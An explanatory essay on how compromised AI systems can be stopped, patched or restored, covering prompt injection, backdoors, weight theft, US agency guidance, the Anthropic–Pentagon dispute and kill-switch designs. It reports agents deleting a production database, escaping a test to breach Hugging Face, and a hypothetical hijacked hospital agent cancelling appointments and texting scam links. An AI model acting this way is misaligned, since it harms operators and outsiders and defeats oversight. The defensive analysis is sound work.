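# Intervening in compromised AI systems: when developers may disable, patch or recover a deployed model, with or without the owner's consent

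## What a compromised AI system is, and who can reach it

A compromised AI system is one that no longer acts only for the people entitled to direct it. An attacker may have taken it over, someone may have tampered with it or stolen it, or it may have begun taking serious actions that nobody asked for. Security teams have dealt with compromised computers for decades, and much of what they know applies to AI systems too. But the compromised system may be an agent, which can act through tools, accounts or code as well as answer questions. The company that best understands the fault may also lack the means or the right to reach the system.

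That company is usually the developer, which trained the model or supplies it. The operator is the developer's customer and runs the model in its own product or work. For example, a bank that answers its customers' questions with one of OpenAI's models is an operator. When something goes wrong, the rescuer might be the developer, a cloud host, a security firm or a public authority. The rescuer can disable the system (stop all or part of it), patch it (change it to fix the fault) or recover it (return it to a state that people can trust).

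### How a system becomes compromised

The simplest way to compromise an AI system is to steal a password or an access key. Developers sell access to their models through accounts, and a customer's software identifies itself with an access key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. In October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some people reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of a BleepingComputer article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The model itself works normally in such a case. Stopping the thief can be slow, because the account holder has to cancel the key with the company that issued it and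 may not know about the leak.

A hijacker can also target an agent without access to the account, by planting hostile instructions in what the agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because language models receive both instructions and reading material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a law firm's assistant summarises incoming email, and one message ends with a line in white type telling it to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant may obey. If it keeps notes between sessions, it may also copy the line into them and obey it again after someone has deleted the email. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where it identified several problems, including that standard monitoring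 of networks, devices and logins may not detect prompt injection.

Tampering goes deeper because it changes the model itself. A model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Someone who can change the weights or the training data can build in a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. For example, a contractor might retrain a code-review model to approve any change containing a certain phrase. Tampering can happen before delivery, at the developer or one of its suppliers, or afterwards, when an intruder replaces a file on the operator's server. In guidance reported by TechInformed, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners tell organisations to demand a list of an AI system's components and to identify the suppliers and subcontractors behind it.

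Other thieves only want the weights, which are a very large file that anyone with a copy can run. If an employee of a cloud company sold a copy to a fraud ring, the ring could run the model on its own machines, remove the safeguards and use it to write scam messages. The original would keep serving its customers with no sign of trouble, and the developer could not stop the copy by cancelling accounts.

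Sometimes an AI system does damage without an attacker. In spring 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, found during routine work that its credentials did not match, and responded by deleting the company's whole production database and its backups. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive attributed this to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. That count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who thinks the real total is probably over 80. About half of the disclosed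 incidents reached outside parties, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### What the US agencies mean by a control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint advice on agents that act outside their instructions. It contains ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. The advice covers everything from preparation to public reporting and, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, includes verifying containment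 before anyone restarts an agent.

The central term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The measure can be implicit. The event can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and need not affect outsiders. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without authorisation, contact outside parties, carry out unauthorised financial transactions or exploit a setting that a human got wrong. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because nobody asked for it and even a company that grants blanket permissions has an implicit policy against losing its production database.

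An action is "uninstructed" here only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. So when the law firm's assistant forwards the inbox because it followed a hidden line of text, the action counts as instructed by the attacker. The agencies treat an intentionally backdoored model in the same way. They write in a footnote that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident. That wording seems to leave room for a mixed case, in which a prompt injection triggers an agent's actions and the agent then does further damage that the attacker never asked for.

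The agencies don't argue for the rule in the footnote, but the next one makes their reasoning fairly clear. There they compare their new term with the older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. A hijacked agent is first a target, and security teams already have procedures for dealing with systems that have been attacked.

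NIST staff had made nearly the same distinction at the May workshop. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) classed prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise as "AI under attack", put misuse and malfunction in a separate category, and planned separate work on each. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering a two-part update of its main incident-response guide, with one part on attacks and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The workshop report that NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both. The exclusion therefore looks like a division of labour rather than a judgement that hijacking matters less.

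It has still drawn complaints. Mitiga's co-founder calls it a blind spot for companies that could become victims. BeyondTrust's expert, in the article that Lebanon24 summarises, finds the distinction hard to apply because an investigator can see an agent's identity, permissions and logged actions during an incident, but often doesn't know its intent. Both firms sell security products, and BeyondTrust specialises in identity, which may help explain their emphasis. Their practical point still seems right. If an agent starts sending customers strange links, the log can look much the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and whoever has to stop the agent may not have time to find out.

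### Who can reach the system

A rescuer's options depend heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers reach it over a network. A customer-run model runs on computers the operator or its cloud provider controls. Those computers may be connected to the internet or on an isolated network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

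| Where the model runs | Who can see what it does | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer sees what the agent reads, writes and asks its tools to do; the operator sees the effects in its own systems | The developer can cut off the model or the account; the operator can disconnect the agent and revoke its logins | The developer changes the model; the operator changes its instructions, tools and permissions | The developer restores the model; the operator restores its own data and accounts |
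| Customer-run, with an internet connection | The operator; the developer sees only what the operator's copy reports back | The operator; the cloud provider, by suspending the machines; the developer, only if the product includes a remote stop | The operator; the developer, through updates that the operator's system accepts | The operator, usually with a clean copy from the developer |
| Customer-run, on an isolated network | The operator and anyone it admits to the network | The operator and whoever hosts the network for it | The operator; the developer, only through a new version that the operator installs | The operator, from a clean version that it holds or that the developer delivers |
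| Open-weight | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, or the host of their machines | Anyone who holds the weights | Whoever runs the copy, from a published version |

Even with a hosted model, neither the developer nor the customer sees everything. The developer holds the record of the agent's steps, as the TechRadar piece points out, while the customer holds the audit logs of its login system, cloud services and databases. The developer can see what the agent said or called, but only the customer can see what those calls did. Stopping an agent may also require both. The developer can shut off the model, but the tokens that let the agent into the customer's systems may stay valid until the customer revokes them, and the agencies advise developers to revoke only the credentials under their own control. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop said isolating one machine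 may not be enough to contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services.

The best public evidence on whether a developer can reach a model on an isolated network comes from a lawsuit. In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, one on autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance of Americans. The government argued in part that Anthropic's safeguards gave the company an "operational veto" over military operations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in one of the two resulting cases, asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic (2026) answered that once Claude is running in the Department's classified systems, the company has no access to it, cannot see how the military uses it and has no technical means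 to disable or alter it. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarized this as no "kill switch". Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests and approves every model first. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government ended up not disputing it.

Anthropic still lost in the D.C. Circuit. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a California district judge set aside one designation in August 2026, but that the D.C. Circuit upheld another, under a different statute, by two votes to one in September. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of that statute, by training restrictions into it. At least one court thus gives legal weight to the fact that a developer decides much of a model's behavior before delivery, even if it has no access to the model afterward.

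Developers have even less control over open-weight models. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. The developer is in much the same position with a stolen copy of a hosted model, except that the thief has good reason to hide it.

### Who owns what, and the hospital's booking agent

Someone who can reach a system is not necessarily entitled to do so, and a single system can have several owners. Scientific American reports that from late 2024 Claude was available on a Palantir platform with a cloud security level up to "secret". The model came from one company, the platform from another, and the users worked for the government. Controlling the computer also doesn't confer a right to alter the model. The US Defense Department has to obtain intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify and upgrade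 the AI systems they supply, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

A hospital group, for example, might use an agent to book appointments. The developer owns the model's weights and licenses them to the group. The group runs its own copy of the model on machines that a cloud provider owns and rents to it, and the copy receives the developer's updates over the internet. The hospital group holds the cloud account and the logins that the agent uses to get into the booking and messaging systems. The group is also responsible for the data, but patients have rights over what it records about them, so nobody owns the data in quite the way one owns a server.

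The agent reads patients' emails, referral letters from family doctors and its own notes from earlier sessions. It can write to the appointment calendar, the waiting list and the system that texts patients. It cannot write to medical records or prescriptions.

An attacker posing as a patient sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent copies them into its notes. The agent then cancels some real patients' appointments and texts those patients a link to a payment page that the attacker controls. Under the agencies' definition, this is not a control incident, because an adversary told the agent what to do. The agent keeps booking everyone else's appointments correctly, so the staff notice nothing at first. The developer won't find out unless the hospital group shares its logs or someone else reports the problem.

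## Should the developer keep the power to intervene?

A developer has to decide early whether it wants to be able to stop or repair the systems its customers run. Once a model is running on someone else's computers, the developer can't add a remote stop or an update route unless the owner gives it access. So it has to build both before release and persuade customers to accept them while nothing is wrong.

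### The case for keeping it

The advice to keep the power goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They told the developers of the most capable models to "maintain control over model access" and to be careful with partners who hold the weights. They argued that testing before release will miss some dangers because some problems appear only once a model is exposed to real attackers and other software. Users also make models more capable after release, for example by giving them tools.

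In one scenario, a company lets customers send its model more requests per hour. Agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes now run without a break, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists later discover that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back a limit for everyone except customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services. The company can do this because every request passes through its computers.

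A developer in that position may also notice an attack before its customers do. If forty companies receive an email with the same hidden instruction, each sees at most one odd message, while the developer of a hosted model could see the pattern. But the developer isn't always the first to notice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

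The developer's claim to be the only one who can repair the model is stronger, at least where the weights are secret. A hospital can take away its booking agent's tools or rewrite its instructions, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model. If the fault is a backdoor in the weights, new instructions may not remove it.

O'Brien and colleagues were writing about models that mostly answered questions, and agents have made intervention harder. If the developer cuts off the model, a tool may still carry out instructions the agent has already sent, and messages or payments that have gone out are not recalled. Perez also reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found promises to delay or withhold dangerous models, but no commitment to keep the ability to stop a model that is already running. All three companies can cut off their hosted models in practice,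 but they haven't said how they would use that ability.

A developer that keeps the power to intervene may still not use it in time, partly for commercial reasons. O'Brien and colleagues expected customers to become dependent on new models. They thought a company that withdrew one would risk damage to its reputation, lost income and possibly a lawsuit, while its competitors carried on selling.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

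Perez has also produced some of the best evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The data come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses since 2003. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez then settled their disagreements and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%.

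The rules counted an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and some bruising, and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this didn't count as a stop because the harm was already over. Some of the 80% must be events like this one, which nobody could have deliberately interrupted.

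Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops, more than any other group, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch. So when a harmful system stops, it is usually because some organisation had the authority and the opportunity to stop it.

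Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of those incidents, somebody already had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided one. Perez classes what was missing as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make someone else use it, and as technical if somebody would still have had to build the means. COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of the legal kind. American courts used it for years although critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of doing so.

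Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents and technical means were missing in 126, but these proportions vary greatly by type of harm and type of system. The table breaks down the incidents by each.

| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
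| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that is not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The bottom row is weaker support for building control into agents before release than it first appears. It rests on 35 incidents, and of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better vision, and a remote stop by the developer would come too late to help. The study therefore offers little evidence about a hijacked booking agent.

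The analysis has other weaknesses. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two language models' labels matched in roughly 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the labels matched, and changed 5. Nobody measured how often the labels matched on whether a gap was legal or technical, and one coding rule put deepfakes and similar content in the legal category. The database also contains only what people report. A company that quietly stops an agent before it does harm rarely makes the news, so the true share of systems stopped is probably higher than 20%.

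The most relevant result here seems to be the 340 incidents in which somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. They make up 35% of the incidents in which the system wasn't stopped, and in those cases giving somebody another way to stop it might have changed nothing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of War treated a developer's supposed power over its deployed model as a threat to national security. Most of the facts of the department's dispute with Anthropic are uncontested, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets them out at length in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

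The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later found these threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

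Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Department made formal in early March.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in military decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two limits. His alarm is understandable, because no commander wants to call a supplier during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative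 think tank, makes the general point that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about what their own tools will do.

Anthropic denied in sworn evidence that it has any remote kill switch. It added that it can't send an update in the ordinary sense, because it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Department must approve the replacement like any other model. It also said that Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but that Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, including the two disputed limits.

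According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government backed away from its backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and stretched a statute that covers sabotage by "an adversary". She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal decision, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

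On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation, which rests on a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that reading, the lack of a kill switch hardly mattered, because the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train more restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the statute to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading lets the government exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. The ruling bars Claude from Defense Department work but not from the rest of the government.

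On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's decision stands in the meantime.

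According to National Law Review, the decision could affect ordinary software, because a company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and a company that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. If courts accept that reading, any developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to give up the channel it would use to close a backdoor.

The Department had already dealt with the danger Michael described, by running its own copies of Claude and testing every replacement. But this means that if an intruder tampered with a copy on a classified network, the Department would have to notice, stop the copy itself and then wait for Anthropic to deliver a clean one. An organisation with its own cyber command may accept that arrangement, but a hospital group with six IT staff probably shouldn't.

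### Coercion and dependence

A developer can't promise that it alone will decide when to use its power to intervene, because a government can order it to act. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and already known. By 1 July Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass and restored access worldwide, Perez reports.

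Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could withdraw them, repair the fault and restore them in under three weeks. That hosting also made it possible for one government to take a product away from customers worldwide without publishing its order or stating the legal basis.

Europeans were worrying about this before June. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. A few weeks earlier it had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise offers some protection, but Anthropic also contested the June order and still had to withdraw the models.

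Removing the remote stop from a product wouldn't solve this problem for most customers, because anyone who uses a hosted model depends on the host, which can always stop serving them. The risk is a reason to run one's own copy or keep a second supplier ready, and O'Brien and colleagues already advised developers to define fallback options for their customers. The objection is stronger for models that customers run themselves. A European ministry that runs its own copy, with no connection to the developer in California, could keep using it during a diplomatic dispute. If the developer can stop that copy remotely, the developer's government can in effect stop it too.

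### Mistakes and theft

Developers also make mistakes without government pressure. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because nobody had adapted the safeguards for a public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But a developer that can block dangerous requests about diseases will sometimes block legitimate requests from people fighting those diseases. The sensible response is to keep interventions narrow and easy to reverse, as in the scenario where emergency services keep their access while everyone else faces a limit.

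Someone could also steal the power to intervene. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., publicly refused to put kill switches or backdoors into the company's chips. He argued that such controls are permanent weaknesses that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. At the time, some American lawmakers wanted chips that could report their location, and a Chinese regulator had just questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors. Researchers had proposed going further, and Perez cites one design in which a chip works only while its owner holds a periodically renewed licence key.

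Nvidia wanted to sell chips in both countries, so it had a commercial reason to say this. Reber's argument is still a good one for hardware, because an owner can't easily replace a flawed circuit in thousands of processors. It's weaker for software that the owner knows about and can switch off. Reber himself accepted features such as remote wiping on a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

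The harm a thief could do also depends on which power the developer kept. With a stolen stop command, an attacker could shut down the booking systems of every hospital that uses the agent, disrupting them for a day or two. With a stolen update channel, the attacker could send those hospitals a model with a backdoor, and they might run it for months. Technical protection can make either theft harder, but no one can steal the power to change customers' copies from a developer that never had it.

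### The open-weight objection

If anyone can download and run a capable model that its developer cannot stop, keeping the power to stop other models might seem to burden only honest customers. O'Brien and colleagues accept part of this argument, calling their own restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it told the government that other public models could do much the same as the ones it had to withdraw.

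The objection is stronger against stops meant to keep capabilities from criminals than against stops meant to protect people from a compromised system. A fraud ring that loses its OpenAI account can switch to an open-weight model the same afternoon, so control over hosted models only partly keeps capabilities from criminals. But the hospital's hijacked booking agent is the one that can cancel patients' appointments and text them a false payment link, so stopping it helps them even if other models are available.

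Some customers will want open weights because nobody can recall them. Their copy keeps running if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order from its government, and they can hire any competent firm to repair it. But they lose a supplier that watches for attacks, and most rent their machines from a cloud company that can still shut them off.

### Who else could hold the power

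The simplest compromise is to let developers keep the power to intervene only in hosted models. This gives a thief no new way in, because a host can already stop its own service, and it is roughly what O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. But it does not cover the hospital group, which runs its own copy and may have no one who could diagnose a tampered model.

The group could control the stop itself. Perez explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or something similar that the customer's staff can use, and that no public authority may press it. This protects the customer's independence, but people don't always press the button. Perez describes an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without touching the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The hospital's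 staff have an even harder task, because the hijacked agent looks fine to them. If the customer controls the stop, somebody still has to raise the alarm, and a closed model still needs its developer to repair it.

A public body could order the stop instead. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, although Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security such a power. An agency has no commercial reason to wait, but it rarely has its own access to the system, so it would need ways to contact the developer, the operator and the cloud host, and to check that each had complied. After Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon, it's also hard to assume a government would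 never use the power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process based on statute and technical facts.

Sharing the power between the developer and the customer looks like the best arrangement for most customer-run systems. The Pentagon already uses a version of this for new models, in which Anthropic supplies the replacement and the Department decides whether to run it. Sharing works well for changes to a model, because a thief who took over the developer's update channel would still have to get past the customer's tests. But it is too slow for stopping a model, since two organisations might have to reach agreement in the middle of the night while an agent texts false links to patients.

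So the customer should probably approve every change, while either side should be able to pause the parts of a system that people can do without for a few hours. The hospital group could let the developer suspend the agent's text messages on its own judgement, because staff can telephone patients instead. The group might keep sole control over pausing the booking calendar, since a mistaken pause there would turn sick people away. A military customer could reasonably refuse any outside pause, as long as it has its own people who will notice when something is wrong.

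## Building a channel that only authorised people can use

Suppose the hospital group lets the developer pause its agent's text messages but keeps the final say over any change to the model. The group's computers then need a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one. They also need a rule for what to do when no order arrives, because an attacker who can't forge a message may still be able to block it. An intervention channel is the route that carries stop orders, updates and restored versions to a deployed system. Intervention channels have four main designs, and one product can combine several.

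Three of the four rely on digital signatures. The sender signs each order with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A thief with the private key can sign orders that look genuine, so much of the engineering goes into protecting that key and limiting the damage if it leaks.

### A permission check on every request

With a hosted model, the developer can check each request against a list of what it has stopped. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system of this kind for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track every research job that draws output from a model and to stop any of them quickly.

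ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room controls access to a model. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Registration ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches its identifier to every request it makes. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the chips) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a person or an automatic monitor has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

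Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, explains that one job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve many jobs. The stop applies to the job's identifier, so every engine refuses that job and keeps serving the others. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers write their own job code and change it often. The engines' code is more uniform, and a stop there works even if the job's code is broken.

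The refusal takes effect at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that lets the system cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to act.

If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse every request until it returns, which engineers call failing closed. Diario TI reports that in November this already applied to all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. Failing closed seems sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes computing time and annoys some researchers, but it would be a harder choice for a service that hospitals use.

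Control Room doesn't cover the models that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI says its customer-facing service is more centralised and already has tools for taking models down, but as Diario TI points out, it didn't say how quickly they work. A developer could build the same check for customers, using an identifier for each account or agent instead of each job. It could then stop one hospital's agent without affecting other customers.

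Even so, a refusal only prevents new output. In OpenAI's design, the job's own code keeps running after the stop. An agent's code would too, so its tools could finish any calls the agent had already made.

### Signed updates

When a customer runs the model, the developer has to send its orders to the customer's computers. The Update Framework is a public specification for doing this safely. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The framework works regardless of what the files contain, so it can deliver a model's weights as well as ordinary software.

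Alongside the model, the developer publishes four kinds of signed file, called root, timestamp, snapshot and targets. The customer's computer starts with a trusted root file that came with the product. Each time it looks for an update, it works through them in order:

1. It looks for a newer root file, which names the keys that count for the other three. The new file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, and its version number must be exactly one higher.
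2. It downloads the timestamp file, which the developer's system re-signs frequently and which identifies the latest snapshot.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, which gives the current version number of each list of approved files.
4. It downloads the targets file, which is the list itself. For each approved file it gives the size and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.
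5. It downloads the model and compares it with the hash. Only then can the customer's software install it.

The computer also checks signatures, expiry dates and version numbers, and rejects any list older than one it has already accepted. Old signatures remain genuine, so if version 7 of a model has a backdoor that version 8 removes, an attacker could offer version 7 again with the developer's real signature. The computer would reject it because it has already accepted a later list. If the developer wants customers to go back to an older model, it signs a new list with a higher number that names the old file.

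The developer can require several signatures on any of these files. If it issues five keys for the targets file and requires three, a thief with two can't get a false model accepted. The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it all day, but it can't approve a model. The developer should keep the root keys offline. If one leaks, the holders of the others can sign a new root file that removes it. A computer that has been switched off for a year can still catch up by checking each root file in turn. But if a thief gets enough root keys to meet the signature requirement, the specification advises assuming that the thief has taken over customers' machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

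Collecting three signatures takes time, which is acceptable for releasing a new model but bad for an emergency stop. To avoid the delay, the framework lets the holders of the targets keys authorise another key to sign only certain files. A developer could give its night staff a key that signs a small settings file, with one line that controls whether the agent may send texts. Someone who stole that key could stop the agent sending texts, but couldn't replace the model.

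An attacker who controls the network can still block updates. The customer's computer detects this once its latest timestamp file expires, but the specification lets the product's developer decide how it responds. By default, the old model keeps running with its backdoor. At a minimum, the product should alert someone at the hospital when it has gone a day without a valid timestamp.

Signatures also don't show whether a model is any good. If someone plants a backdoor in a model before the developer's staff sign it, every customer receives a model with a valid signature and a backdoor. This is one reason for customers to test a new model before they install it.

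### Licences that expire

A time-limited licence lets the developer disable a customer's copy of the model even if an attacker blocks the developer's messages. The copy regularly sends a request to the developer's licence server, which checks that the developer hasn't revoked that copy and returns a signed licence with an expiry time. The copy stops when its licence expires unless it has a new one. The developer can therefore disable the copy by declining to renew its licence, and an attacker can't keep it running by blocking the connection because that also prevents renewal.

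The difficulty is choosing how long a licence should last. Suppose it lasts T hours, each copy renews when its licence runs out, and customers' renewals are spread evenly over time. When the developer revokes a copy, its licence has between zero and T hours left, so the copy keeps running for T/2 hours on average. If the licence server fails for D hours, every copy whose licence runs out during the failure stops. This affects a share D/T of customers, or all of them if D is at least T.

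If licence renewal fails for six hours, a quarter of customers with 24-hour licences lose service, for three hours on average. Averaged over all customers, the loss is 45 minutes. With one-hour licences, every customer loses service, for five and a half hours on average. The advantage of the shorter licence is that a revoked copy keeps running for only half an hour on average, instead of twelve hours.

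| Licence | How long a revoked copy runs on | Customers stopped by a six-hour failure | Average time lost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, renewed at expiry | 12 hours on average, 24 at most | 25% | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour, renewed at expiry | 30 minutes on average, 1 hour at most | 100% | 5.5 hours |
| 7 hours, renewed every hour | 6.5 hours on average, 7 at most | 0% | None |

The last row shows that renewing early helps. A copy that holds a seven-hour licence and renews it every hour always has at least six hours left, so it keeps running through the failure. If the developer revokes the licence, the copy still stops sooner on average than one with a 24-hour licence. The developer's server has to handle 24 requests a day from each customer instead of one, which is a small load. But a failure of more than seven hours would stop every customer's copy.

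A six-hour outage is plausible. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI's services were down or degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 in the evening, Pacific time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. A new monitoring service, installed to improve reliability, had overloaded the software managing OpenAI's computers. A licence server failure of the same length would have stopped about 18% of customers on 24-hour licences and all of those on one-hour licences.

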